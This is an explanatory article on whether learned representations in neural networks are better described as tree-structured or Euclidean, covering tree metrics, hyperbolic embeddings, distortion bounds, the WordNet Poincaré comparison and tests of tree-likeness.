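# Tree-structured versus Euclidean geometry of learned representations in neural networks

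## What does it mean for a representation to be tree-structured or Euclidean?

A neural network represents words, images and sentences as vectors, which are lists of real numbers. Training adjusts the network so that these vectors are useful for its task, and inputs with related meanings tend to end up with related vectors. Researchers therefore treat the vectors as points in a space and study their arrangement. Some describe the arrangement as a tree, in which "animal" branches into "mammal" and "bird", and "mammal" into "dog" and "cat". Others describe it with Euclidean geometry, the flat geometry taught in school, in which straight-line distances, angles and directions would carry meaning. Each description covers several different claims, and some of the "tree" claims are compatible with some of the "Euclidean" ones.

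### How a network represents its input

Most of this research is on language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each. Its layers then update the vectors in sequence, mixing in information from the surrounding text, so that halfway through the layers the vector for "bank" can already reflect an earlier mention of a river. The vector for a given token at a given layer is the model's representation of that token at that layer. Each token therefore has one representation per layer, and the geometry of these representations can differ between layers.

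To choose the next token, the model uses a second set of vectors: one *unembedding vector* for every token in its vocabulary. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, write λ(x) for the final vector that the layers compute from a text x, and γ(y) for the unembedding vector of a token y. The model scores y by the dot product of the two (multiply them coordinate by coordinate, then add up) and converts the scores into probabilities:

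P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′))

where the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. Unembedding vectors are a convenient place to look for the geometry of word meaning, because each token has exactly one of them, whatever the context.

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is an animal". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more loosely, for any concept or relation that researchers try to measure in the representations or to change by intervening on them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that a single neuron, which is one coordinate of a representation, can respond to several kinds of feature. Researchers therefore search for features in combinations of coordinates, largely with two tools.

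A *probe* is a small model trained to predict one chosen property from a network's representations. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the coordinates and add a constant. The results depend heavily on which property the researcher chooses. Lee and colleagues describe a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Linear probes reached only 62 to 75% accuracy when trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones, but 99% when trained to distinguish "my" pieces from "your" pieces. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it.

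A *sparse autoencoder* finds feature directions in a representation without the researcher choosing a property in advance. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains the method's premise that a representation is a weighted sum of such directions. The autoencoder learns a large dictionary of them, often with far more entries than the vector has coordinates, and is trained to reconstruct each vector from only a few entries. Researchers then look at which inputs activate each entry. In Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, one entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge.

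### Three meanings of "tree-structured"

In the strictest sense, a representation is tree-structured if the distances between its points form a *tree metric*, meaning that they equal path lengths between points on some tree. Suppose "animal" has the children "mammal" and "bird", "mammal" has the children "dog" and "cat", "bird" has the children "eagle" and "parrot", and every branch has length 1. The path from dog to cat has length 2 (up to "mammal" and down again), and so does the path from eagle to parrot. The path from either mammal to either bird has length 4.

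The *four-point condition* uses only the distances between points to test for a tree metric. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each split gives a sum of the two distances within the pairs. The condition holds for these points if the two largest sums are equal. For comparison, man, woman, king and queen can be placed at the corners of a square with sides of length 2, so that moving along one side changes sex and moving along an adjacent side changes rank.

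| Pairs on the tree | Sum | Pairs on the square | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat, eagle–parrot | 2 + 2 = 4 | man–woman, king–queen | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| dog–eagle, cat–parrot | 4 + 4 = 8 | man–king, woman–queen | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| dog–parrot, cat–eagle | 4 + 4 = 8 | man–queen, woman–king | 2.83 + 2.83 = 5.66 |

The animals pass because their two largest sums are both 8. The square fails because its two largest sums are 5.66 and 4, so no tree can reproduce its distances. Two independent properties, such as sex and rank, produce a square when they matter equally, but a tree has to split people by one before the other.

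The test is based on Buneman's theorem that a finite set of distances is a tree metric exactly when every four of its points pass (Petrov and Salimov, *A note on generalized four-point inequality*, 2024). The tree may need branch points that are missing from the data (*On minimum spanning tree-like metric spaces*, 2015), and the four animals pass without any vector for "mammal". The distances also don't determine which end of the tree is the general one. Points on a straight line always pass, because a line is a tree that never branches, so a set of distances can be both Euclidean and a tree metric. For example, placing cold, cool, warm and hot at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives sums of 2, 4 and 4.

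Real representations rarely pass this test exactly, so researchers measure how far apart the two largest sums are. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measure this gap across the layers of ten language models in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*. They caution that even a small gap would not prove that a model stores an explicit tree.

An *ultrametric* is a tree metric in which all the leaves are equally far from the root. It can be tested three points at a time, because the two longest sides of every triangle must be equal. Dog, cat and eagle pass with sides of 2, 4 and 4. If the parrot's branch is lengthened from 1 to 2, the three pair sums become 5, 9 and 9, so the distances still fit a tree. But dog, eagle and parrot then form a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5, so the distances are no longer ultrametric. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023)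 derives the four-point condition from the ultrametric one, but as this example shows, the reverse does not hold. Ultrametric distances also sort points into nested groups. A ball is the set of all points within some fixed distance of a given point, and Martins (2025), in *Learning with the p-adics*, notes that two such balls either have no point in common or lie one inside the other.

"Tree-structured" can also refer to nesting, with no distances involved. Park and colleagues assign each attribute the set of tokens that have it, and count "dog" as subordinate to "mammal" if every token in the "dog" set is also in the "mammal" set. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) applies this idea to representations by requiring that a child feature be present only when its parent is, so a vector that encodes "corgi" must also encode "dog". Researchers have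 not settled what else a hierarchy of features should satisfy. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues found no agreed requirements in the literature and drew up their own in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026).

Under the remaining meaning, general concepts lie near an origin and specific ones farther out. This meaning comes from work with *hyperbolic space*, a negatively curved space in which the available room grows exponentially with distance from any point. A circle of radius 10 has a circumference of about 63 in the flat plane and about 69,000 in the hyperbolic plane with the standard curvature of −1. A tree in which every node has two children has 1,024 nodes at depth 10 and twice as many one step further down, so it soon runs out of room in the flat plane but never does in the hyperbolic one. With the root at the centre, depth in the tree becomes distance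 from the centre. Lee and colleagues credit Nickel and Kiela (2017) with hyperbolic word vectors that capture tree-like hierarchies more efficiently than Euclidean vectors do in low dimensions. Flat space can hold trees too, but with more dimensions or less accuracy.

Hyperbolic space also nearly satisfies the four-point condition everywhere. Petrov and Salimov quote a bound showing that the largest sum exceeds the next largest by at most 2 ln 3, about 2.2, however far apart the four points lie. In the flat plane, the excess for a square is 0.83 times its side, so it grows without limit as the square gets larger. All points of hyperbolic space are geometrically equivalent, so the curvature does not force general concepts to the middle. Choosing an origin and placing "entity" or "animal" there is a further claim.

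A set of representations can be tree-structured in one of these ways and not in the others. The temperature words fit a tree metric, although "hot" is not a kind of "warm". "Corgi" can imply "dog" regardless of where their vectors lie. The vectors for "animal", "dog" and "corgi" could also point in the same direction and get longer in that order, so their lengths would rank them by generality without forming any branches.

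### Two meanings of "Euclidean"

Standard networks' representations are Euclidean by construction in one sense, because the networks compute with real numbers and their representations are points in an ordinary real vector space. Martins explores networks that instead use the p-adic numbers, whose distances are ultrametric, and describes this as a radical departure from existing practice. Calling a language model's representations "Euclidean" in this sense describes how the software stores them, and the distances between those points may or may not fit a tree.

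The other sense is the empirical claim that flat distances, angles and directions carry the meaning. Its best-known form is the *linear representation hypothesis*. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues popularised the version in which networks represent features as directions in representation space. Lee and colleagues counted 447 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2025, up from two in 2022. Their survey separates a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Language models arrange days of the week and months of the year in circles, which is evidence against the strong version. The weak version is hard to refute because a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature offered as a counterexample.

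A circle breaks the rule of one direction per feature, but it lies in a flat plane, so it is still Euclidean. It also fits a tree poorly. If the months are evenly spaced around the circle, January, April, July and October are the corners of a square, and they fail the four-point condition just as man, woman, king and queen did. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) argues that such circles can arise even when a network compresses features that are each one-dimensional, and says that the field has no consensus on how to formulate the hypothesis.

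*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of formulations. In one, a relation is a constant offset, so that "king" minus "man" roughly equals "queen" minus "woman". Another requires that a linear probe can read the feature, and a third requires that a representation is a sum of feature vectors. The evidence varies with the test. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, completed 75% of analogies correctly on one benchmark and under 30% on a larger one.

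Yao and colleagues also observe that none of these formulations needs angles or lengths. Stretching the whole space tenfold along one axis preserves equal offsets and sums, and a probe with suitably adjusted weights gives the same readings as before. But the stretch does not preserve right angles, and it may move near neighbours far apart. So evidence that directions carry meaning does not automatically support the stronger claim that angles and distances do.

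This matters in practice at the output of a language model. Park and colleagues show that transforming all the unembedding vectors by any invertible matrix, and making the matching inverse change to λ(x), leaves every output probability unchanged. The model's behaviour therefore doesn't determine which distances between unembedding vectors are right, so a researcher has to argue for a choice. Tree metrics have the same problem because they are also made of distances, but nesting doesn't, since "corgi" still implies "dog" after any such transformation.

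### Why the choice of description matters

Interpretability researchers want to monitor what a network represents and sometimes change it, but their tools assume that representations have a particular geometry. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that this is true of sparse autoencoders. Some designs can identify a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from the rest. Others distinguish concepts by angle and assume that every concept occupies the same number of dimensions. Different designs recovered different concepts from the same model.

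An ordinary sparse autoencoder has one flat list of directions, and nothing in its training requires the "dog" entry to be active whenever the "corgi" entry is. The hierarchical design in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* has a small top-level dictionary of general concepts, each with a sub-dictionary that is used only when the general concept is active. Given a sentence about a corgi, the flat version might activate only "corgi", while the hierarchical one activates "dog" and, within it, "corgi". Both can reconstruct the vector well, but someone trying to remove everything about dogs from the network would remove different directions depending on which autoencoder they used.

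To judge whether a hierarchy found inside a network is sensible, researchers usually compare it with WordNet, a database of English words that George Miller's group at Princeton began building by hand in 1985. WordNet groups synonyms into sets and links the sets by the relation "is a kind of". For example, a dog is a kind of canine, a canine is a kind of carnivore, and the chain continues through "mammal" and "animal" up to "entity". Park and colleagues drew more than 900 concepts from WordNet for their tests.

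If a network's representations match WordNet poorly, the network may have no tree, or it may have a different one. WordNet is one of many possible taxonomies that people could devise. It is not strictly a tree, since "dog" sits under both "canine" and "domestic animal". It suits concrete nouns much better than words for emotions, and it does not arrange adjectives in a hierarchy. Other groupings are also reasonable. Biology groups parrots with eagles, while a pet shop groups them with dogs and cats, and ordinary training text contains many examples of both kinds of grouping.

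## Can ordinary vector space hold a tree?

Euclidean space fails on even a very simple tree, as *Constant Curvature Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) notes, but the size of the failure depends on what one measures. Much of the work on hyperbolic representations starts from the premise that flat space is unfit for trees. *Hyperbolic Geometry of Complex Networks* (2010) states that trees need an exponential amount of room for branching, and that "only hyperbolic geometry has it". This argument assumes a space with few dimensions, whereas language models use hundreds or thousands.

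### A separate direction for every branch

In a tree with three leaves, A, B and C, each joined to a centre by a branch of length 1, any two leaves are 2 apart. In flat space, if A and B are 2 apart, the only point at distance 1 from both is their midpoint. The centre would therefore have to be the midpoint of both AB and AC, which would put B and C in the same place. Extra dimensions don't help. If the branches stay at length 1, the best arrangement spaces the leaves evenly around the centre, at 120 degrees to each other, and any two are then 1.73 apart instead of 2.

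If the centre is at the origin and the leaves are at distance 1 along three perpendicular axes, the leaves are √2 apart. The squared distances then equal the tree distances, which are 1 between the centre and a leaf and 2 between two leaves.

This works for every tree. The root goes at the origin, each branch gets a unit vector perpendicular to all the others, and each node goes at the sum of the vectors for the branches between it and the root. In the animal tree of the previous section, "dog" is the sum of an animal-to-mammal vector and a mammal-to-dog vector, and "cat" is the sum of the same animal-to-mammal vector and a mammal-to-cat vector. Subtracting the two cancels the shared branch and leaves two perpendicular unit vectors, so the squared distance is 2. Dog and eagle share no branch, so four vectors remain and the squared distance is 4. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance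 between any two nodes equals the number of branches on the path between them. If the branches have different lengths, a branch of length w gets a vector of length √w.

*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) calls this a Pythagorean embedding. It is also why the sentence-structure probes described in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) match parse-tree distances to squared distances between word vectors.

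A network that arranged its vectors this way would both satisfy the linear representation hypothesis and encode a tree, because every node would be a sum of directions and the sums would contain the whole hierarchy. A researcher could still miss the tree by measuring plain distances instead of squared distances. The four-point test requires the two largest sums to be equal. On the chain animal, mammal, dog, corgi, those sums are 2.83 and 2.73 with plain distances, so the test fails narrowly. With squared distances both sums are 4, so it passes.

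The drawback is that a tree with n nodes has n − 1 branches and needs that many perpendicular directions. A vocabulary of 80,000 nouns would need far more dimensions than any language model's vectors have. Many more directions fit in the same space if they only have to be nearly perpendicular. Two random unit vectors in 2,048 dimensions typically have a dot product of magnitude about 0.02. If each branch gets a random direction, the squared distance between two nodes typically differs from the tree distance by a fraction of about √(2/d) in d dimensions, or 3% in 2,048 dimensions, however long the path is. The error for the worst pair in a big tree will be larger, but it grows very slowly with the number of nodes.

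### When both descriptions are exactly true

Every finite ultrametric fits into flat space with its original distances intact, without the squaring that trees in general need. Squaring all the distances in an ultrametric gives another ultrametric, since the two longest sides of each triangle remain equal. The squared values are therefore distances on some tree, and the perpendicular-branch construction above places the points so that their squared flat distances equal those values. Taking square roots gives back the original distances.

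For example, the distances between the four animals are 2 and 4, and their squares are 4 and 16. A tree with lower branches of length 2 and upper branches of length 6 has 4 and 16 as its distances (2 + 2 = 4, and 2 + 6 + 6 + 2 = 16), so vectors of length √2 and √6 put the four animals in the right places. *Roundness properties of ultrametric spaces* (2012) shows that n + 1 points need exactly n dimensions, so the four animals need three.

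The distances between these four vectors are both tree-structured and Euclidean, so no experiment could decide between the two descriptions. Once "mammal" is added, the tree distances are no longer Euclidean. In the tree, "mammal" is at distance 1 from both "dog" and "cat", which are 2 apart, so in flat space it must be their midpoint. But that midpoint is 3.87 from "eagle", and the tree distance is 3. So it matters whether the general concepts are among the points. A language model's vocabulary has both "mammal" and "dog", but a collection of animal photographs has no point for "mammal".

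### How much error is unavoidable

Mathematicians measure the error by *distortion*, which is the largest ratio of embedded distance to tree distance divided by the smallest. A perfect copy at any scale has distortion 1. The best flat version of the three-leaf star has distortion 2/1.73, or about 1.15. With plain, unsquared distances, the perpendicular construction turns a path of k branches into a distance of √k. The longest path in a binary tree 20 levels deep has 40 branches, so the construction's distortion for that tree is √40, or about 6.3.

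One better arrangement gives each node a component of length 1 along the branch directly above it, √2 along the next branch up, √3 along the one after that, and so on to the root. Two leaves whose paths meet *a* branches up are then √(*a*(*a* + 1)) apart, which is nearly proportional to their tree distance of 2*a*. The arrangement works less well for pairs at different depths, because their components along shared branches no longer cancel.

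With unlimited dimensions, the lowest possible distortion for a complete binary tree of depth h grows as √(log h), a theorem that *Trees and Markov convexity* (2007) credits to Jean Bourgain. For arbitrary trees with n nodes, Jiří Matoušek showed that a constant times √(log log n) always suffices, using an embedding that *(β)-distortion of some infinite graphs* (2015) calls "very clever and delicate". The factor √(log log n) grows very slowly, from about 1.6 for 80,000 nodes to 1.8 for a trillion.

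In *Yet another short proof of Bourgain's distorsion estimate*, Kloeckner (2013) gives a lower bound, with explicit constants, on the distortion of a binary tree of depth h in flat space. Its leading term is √(log₂ h)/(2√2), which is 0.74 at depth 20. Distortion is always at least 1, so the bound rules nothing out at that depth. The leading term reaches 1 only at depth 256, in a tree of about 10⁷⁷ nodes. Distortion above 1 is unavoidable even for a three-leaf star, but with enough dimensions the unavoidable part is minor for any tree that a network could plausibly learn.

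A volume argument shows how serious the distortion is when a tree is embedded in few dimensions. If a complete binary tree of depth h is embedded in d dimensions with distortion D, and the embedding is scaled so that no distance shrinks, then no distance grows by more than a factor of D.

- The tree has 2^h leaves, and any two are at least 2 apart. Balls of radius 1 around them therefore don't overlap.
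- Every leaf is h branches from the root, so its vector lies within Dh of the root's vector. All the balls fit inside one big ball of radius Dh + 1.
- Volume in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of the radius, so 2^h ≤ (Dh + 1)^d.

Rearranging gives

D ≥ (2^(h/d) − 1) / h

For a tree of depth 20, which has about a million leaves, the bound falls quickly as dimensions are added.

| Dimensions | Lower bound on distortion |
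|---|---|
| 2 | 51 |
| 3 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.75 (no constraint) |
| 2,048 | 0.0003 (no constraint) |

In the plane, some distances must stretch at least 51 times as much as others. The same argument gives no useful bound by five dimensions, and in 2,048 dimensions it would start to matter only for a binary tree roughly 30,500 levels deep. The lack of a useful bound doesn't prove that a good embedding exists, but nearly perpendicular directions provide one for the million leaves. The leaves form an ultrametric, and random directions in 2,048 dimensions would typically reproduce their plain distances to within about 2%. *Metric spaces admitting low-distortion embeddings into all n-dimensional Banach spaces* (2014) proves that any n-point ultrametric fits in log₂ n dimensions with distortion below a fixed constant, so 20 dimensions are enough for a million points. That constant may be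 large, however, because the proof's upper bound on distortion is never below 16 for one family of ultrametrics it covers.

Kratsios, Hong and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2023) apply this kind of bound to neural networks in *Capacity Bounds for Hyperbolic Neural Network Representations of Latent Tree Structures*. They state that if a tree has L leaves, with L > 2^d, any standard network that maps it into d-dimensional Euclidean space has a distortion at least on the order of L^(1/d), whatever the network's depth, width or activation function. A hyperbolic network, however, can bring the distortion as close to 1 as desired in two dimensions.

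The Euclidean half of this result needs two qualifications. First, with d = 2,048, the condition requires more than 2^2048 leaves, a number with 617 digits. Second, the theorem is stated for every tree but can't hold for all of them. A comb, which is a long path with one leaf hanging from each node, can have any number of leaves, and it fits in the plane with distortion 3 if the path is drawn as a straight line and the leaves are placed at distance 1 to one side. The bound is therefore best read as a worst case, for trees that are bushy rather than long. The experiments in *Capacity Bounds for Hyperbolic Neural Network Representations of Latent Tree Structures* used trees of 1,000 to 4,000 nodes and two to eight dimensions. The hyperbolic networks had the lower error every time, as one would expect at that size.

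### Sarkar's construction and its price

The hyperbolic plane can hold any finite tree with distortion as close to 1 as desired, and a construction by Sarkar (2011) does it without any training. De Sa, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings*, explain how it works and what it costs. It uses the Poincaré disk, a map of the hyperbolic plane onto the inside of a circle of radius 1. The scale of the map shrinks towards the edge, so that the edge is infinitely far from the centre:

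d(x, y) = arcosh(1 + 2‖x − y‖² / ((1 − ‖x‖²)(1 − ‖y‖²)))

In the hyperbolic plane, the shortest route between two points far from the centre passes close to the centre, much as the path between two siblings on a tree passes through their parent. In the three-leaf star, leaves at distance 1 from the centre and 120 degrees apart are 1.79 from each other, only slightly closer to the tree distance of 2 than the 1.73 of the flat plane. Leaves at distance 10 are 19.71 apart. Dividing these distances by 10 gives branches of length 1 and leaves 1.97 apart, and a larger scale brings that figure still closer to 2.

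Sarkar's construction repeats this at every node. It places the root at the centre of the disk and spaces the root's children evenly on a circle at hyperbolic distance τ. For each child, a reflection that preserves hyperbolic distances moves the child to the centre. The construction places that child's children around it at distance τ, evenly spaced with one slot left for the parent, and the same reflection moves everything back. Once every node has a place, dividing all distances by τ restores the original scale.

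The choice of τ controls the accuracy. For a distortion of at most 1 + ε, De Sa and colleagues use

τ = ((1 + ε)/ε) · 2 ln(m / (π/2))

where m is the largest number of branches that meet at any node. In a binary tree m is 3, so an error of at most 10% needs a τ of about 14.2. Curving the space more strongly has the same effect as stretching the tree, since the condition in *Minimax Rates for Hyperbolic Hierarchical Learning* (2026) depends only on τ multiplied by the square root of the curvature's size.

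This construction needs high numerical precision. In a binary tree of depth 20, that τ puts the leaves at a hyperbolic distance of about 285 from the centre, which is only about 10⁻¹²³ inside the edge of the disk. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, 1 − 10⁻¹²³ rounds to 1, so the computer would place the leaves on the edge, infinitely far away. De Sa and colleagues find that, in general, a hyperbolic distance of d takes about d bits to write down, compared with about log d bits in flat space. The bits needed grow in proportion to the longest path in the tree but only with the logarithm of m, so long chains need more precision than bushy trees. They also prove that no other hyperbolic construction avoids this growth.

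On WordNet's nouns, their version of the construction had a *mean average precision* (MAP) of 0.989 out of 1 in two dimensions. MAP measures whether the nodes linked to a given node are also the nearest to it in the embedding. It depends only on the ranking of the distances, so an embedding can have a high MAP and still have high distortion. The precision required offset much of the hyperbolic plane's saving in dimensions, since each coordinate needed almost 500 bits, or nearly 1,000 bits per noun. With ten dimensions, each coordinate needed only 32 bits, or 320 bits per noun.

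A small example in *Learning phylogenetic trees as hyperbolic point configurations* (2021) also shows that the case for curvature depends on keeping the number of dimensions low. The tree is balanced and binary, with eight leaves. In three strongly curved dimensions, the distances between leaves match the tree almost perfectly, and the paper concludes that hyperbolic space suits trees better than Euclidean space does. But because the leaves are all equally deep, their distances form an ultrametric and fit with no error into seven flat dimensions, four more than the hyperbolic version uses.

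Coordinates may not be needed. Sonthalia and Gilbert's 2020 paper, *Tree! I am no Tree! I am a Low Dimensional Hyperbolic Embedding*, fitted a tree directly to a table of distances and left Sarkar's construction as an optional last step. Their method ran over 10,000 times faster than training hyperbolic vectors and usually gave better results.

*When Curvature Beats Dimension* (Rauniyar, 2025) offers a rule for choosing a space. The rule takes a tree's branching factor, its height, the spread of its branch lengths and the acceptable distortion, and returns either the number of flat dimensions needed or a workable set of hyperbolic parameters. It rests on a proof that the distortion of a balanced tree with branching factor b and height h must scale as (b^(h/2))^(1/d) in d flat dimensions. For the binary tree of depth 20, that expression is 32 in two dimensions, 2 in ten and 1.003 in 2,048,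 each to be multiplied by a constant. The proof covers only balanced trees, but Rauniyar's experiments suggest that the rule also works for moderately unbalanced ones.

### The WordNet comparison

The experiment that did most to popularise hyperbolic representations seemed to show that adding dimensions to flat space hardly helps. In *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, Nickel and Kiela (2017) trained a vector for every noun in WordNet, once in flat space and once in a Poincaré ball, the higher-dimensional version of the Poincaré disk. The data paired each noun with every more general noun above it, so "dog" was paired with both "canine" and "animal". *Embedding Text in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2018), which repeated the task, counts 82,114 nouns and 743,241 pairs. Nickel and Kiela tested the vectors by ranking the more general noun in each pair against unrelated nouns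 by distance from the specific one.

The hyperbolic vectors scored a MAP of 82.3% with five dimensions and 87% with 200. The flat vectors scored 2.4% and 16.8%. With 200 dimensions, the correct noun came about fourth on average in the hyperbolic ranking and 1,157th in the flat one.

In hindsight, the original results contain a sign that something was wrong with the flat vectors. With 200 dimensions, they scored 49% on pairs withheld from training, far above the 16.8% for reconstructing the hierarchy they had trained on. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, but if the space were too small to hold the hierarchy, the vectors should not have done so much better on pairs they had never seen.

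*Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph* (Bansal and Benton, 2021) reran the reconstruction test with Nickel and Kiela's released code and tuned the learning rate separately for each geometry.

| Dimensions | Flat MAP, Nickel and Kiela | Flat MAP, Bansal and Benton | Poincaré MAP, Bansal and Benton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4% | 2.7% | 85.6% |
| 10 | 5.9% | 4.5% | 88.7% |
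| 20 | 8.7% | 11.2% | 89.1% |
| 50 | 14.0% | 88.9% | 89.3% |
| 100 | 16.2% | 91.7% | 89.2% |
| 200 | 16.8% | 92.2% | 89.3% |

At 50 dimensions the Euclidean vectors had caught up with the Poincaré vectors, and at 100 they were ahead. The average rank of the correct noun at 50 dimensions was 1.8 for the Euclidean vectors and 4.9 for the Poincaré vectors.

Nickel and Kiela attributed the old figures to a regularisation method that they had since switched off. Bansal and Benton suspect that this method confined the Euclidean vectors to a ball of radius 1. When they imposed that limit themselves, the 200-dimensional score fell from 92.2% to 12.5%, close to the published 16.8%. With 100 dimensions, a ball of radius 2 gave 38.3%, and a ball of radius 5 restored the full score. Two points in a Euclidean ball of radius 1 are never more than 2 apart. Poincaré vectors must also stay inside a ball of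 radius 1, but hyperbolic distances within it have no upper limit.

The reply does not overturn the enormous hyperbolic advantage at 20 dimensions and below. Bansal and Benton also tested only how well the vectors store a hierarchy they were trained on, and didn't rerun the test on withheld pairs. The upper rows of the table matter little for language models, since even BERT's smaller version used 768 dimensions in 2018. In *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, which examines trained hyperbolic networks, Kim, Kim and Jang (2026) cite the reply as a reason not to treat signs of hierarchy as signs of hyperbolic geometry.

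Even when a space has room for a tree, training may not use that room. *Hyperbolic Latent Geometry for Tree-Structured Prototype Networks* (2026) compares flat and hyperbolic classifiers that learn one reference point per class, with the classes arranged in a tree. The flat classifiers chose the right class more often, by 4 to 6 percentage points. The hyperbolic ones were better at keeping a class's siblings among its five nearest neighbours, although the comparison favoured them by using the best curvature for each number of dimensions. As the number of dimensions rose from two to 64, the flat classifiers' sibling score fell from 0.221 to 0.142. Lack of room can't explain that fall, because 64 flat dimensions can hold every arrangement that two can.

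## How is tree-likeness measured, and what would chance produce?

The usual tests of tree-likeness reduce a table of distances to a single number. Most of them can give a good score to points with no hierarchy, and random points in high dimensions score very well.

### Four-point scores

Half the difference between the two largest sums measures how far four points are from meeting the four-point condition. Any four points on a tree score 0. For the square of man, woman, king and queen, the two largest sums were 5.66 and 4, so the score is 0.83. Doubling every distance doubles the score, so researchers divide it by the largest distance in the set to get the *relative hyperbolicity*, δ_rel. For the square, this is 0.83/2.83, or 0.293.

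A set of 1,000 points contains about 41 billion quadruples, so researchers either sample them or fix one point and go through every choice of the other three. The choice of fixed point can matter, because a fixed point may miss up to half of the largest gap, although Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2019), who use this method in *Hyperbolic Image Embeddings*, say it doesn't. They also double the score so that it runs from 0 to 1, which gives the square a score of 0.586. Scores from different papers can therefore be compared only after checking which convention each paper uses.

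The traditional definition of Gromov hyperbolicity uses the worst quadruple of points in the set, so one bad quadruple determines the result, and the value tends to rise as the sample grows. In *Average Gromov hyperbolicity and the Parisi ansatz*, Chatterjee and Sloman (2019) introduced an average over quadruples instead and proved that if this average is small, a tree can approximately reproduce the distances.

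The average four-point gap also gives a weaker guarantee than the maximum. If the maximum is small, every triangle must be thin, meaning that each side runs close to the other two, as it does on a tree. Gilbert and Yim (2024), in *Hyperbolicity, slimness, and minsize, on average*, show that a small average does not guarantee thin triangles, even typically. They construct a family of graphs whose average gap shrinks towards zero while the typical triangle gets fatter without limit.

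### Counting ultrametric triangles

In an ultrametric triangle, the two longest sides are equal, so the angles opposite them are also equal. Fionn Murtagh's 2004 index measures how often this holds to within a small error. *On the Local Ultrametricity of Finite Metric Data* (Bradley, 2025) describes the procedure, which is to sample triples of points, discard degenerate triangles, and compute the angles from the side lengths. The index is the fraction of triangles in which the angles opposite the two longest sides differ by at most 2 degrees.

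An older index, by Rammal and colleagues (1986), uses the largest ultrametric that never exceeds the measured distances. This index suffers from chaining. For the four temperature words on a line, the ultrametric puts cold and hot only 1 apart, because a chain of steps of length 1 connects them. Bradley reports that Murtagh devised his own index partly to avoid this.

### Fitting a tree or a map

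Another approach is to build the tree that best matches the distances and measure how well it fits. Psychologists did this decades ago with people's judgments of how similar pairs of objects are. Pruzansky, Tversky and Carroll (1982), in *Spatial Versus Tree Representations of Proximity Data*, compared KYST, a program that places objects in a plane, with ADDTREE, which places them on a tree. They generated artificial data from planes and from trees, added noise, and ran both programs on all of it. The program that matched the source of the data fitted better at every noise level. KYST also fitted plane data about as well as ADDTREE fitted tree data, so neither program had a built-in advantage.

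Pruzansky and colleagues found that the skewness of the distances and the proportion of elongated triangles helped to distinguish trees from planes. The earlier examples show both properties. Dog, cat, eagle and parrot have two distances of 2 and four of 4, so most pairs are far apart, and every triangle has one short side and two long ones. The square has four short distances and two long ones, and its triangles have two short sides and one long one. Pruzansky and colleagues then fitted both models to about twenty real data sets, and for most of them either the tree or the plane fitted clearly better.

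That comparison, however, was only between a tree and a two-dimensional map. In *Extended Similarity Trees*, Corter and Tversky (1986) asked 39 people to rate the similarity of nine schematic faces, which combined three head shapes with three expressions. An additive tree explained 58% of the variance in the ratings. A flat map explained 56% in two dimensions, 69% in three and 99% in four, though the four-dimensional map had more than twice as many adjustable numbers as the tree. We can therefore learn little from a comparison with a plane about a network whose vectors have thousands of coordinates.

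The tree also depended on the measure of similarity. Its main split was by head shape when Corter and Tversky used ratings, but by expression when they counted how often people confused the faces with each other.

ADDTREE builds its tree from the four-point sums. For each set of four items, the pairs in the smallest sum get 2 points, those in the middle sum get 1, and those in the largest get 0. ADDTREE then merges the pairs with the highest totals into clusters, averages their distances to everything else, and repeats until two or three clusters remain.

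A tree with n leaves has up to 2n − 3 adjustable branch lengths, so it can explain much of the variance in a small data set by chance. Corter and Tversky report that an additive tree explained 88% of the variance for seven Romance languages and 82% for twenty sports. The language tree has 11 branch lengths for 21 distances, and the sports tree has 37 for 190. If the distances were independent random numbers and the shape of the tree were fixed in advance, 11 lengths would still explain about half of the variance and 37 about a fifth. The sports result is therefore stronger evidence of tree structure, despite its lower percentage.

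Modern tree-fitting programs also return a tree whatever the data. The method of Sonthalia and Gilbert starts from three points, whose distances always fit a tree exactly if the tree may have an extra branch point in the middle. It then sorts every other point into one of seven zones around that small tree and repeats the process within each zone. If the distances form a tree metric, the method recovers the original tree exactly. For other data it has no guarantee on the overall error, so the error has to be measured afterwards.

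The remaining approach fits a Euclidean map and a hyperbolic map to the same distances and compares their errors. Chen, Stier and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Framework for Testing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Structure*, did this with human brain scans, using each brain region's responses to pictures of objects. In nearly all regions, the hyperbolic map had lower stress, which measures error in the distances. But the two kinds of map preserved the ranking of the distances about equally well, so the hyperbolic map's advantage depends on which error measure is used.

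Hyperbolic maps can also have an unfair advantage. Khrulkov and colleagues note that the hyperbolic formulas turn into the Euclidean ones as the curvature goes to zero. If the curvature is free to vary, a hyperbolic map can therefore come as close as desired to any Euclidean map with the same number of dimensions, so its best possible error is never higher, even for perfectly flat data. A lower error is evidence of curvature only if the improvement is larger than flat data would show.

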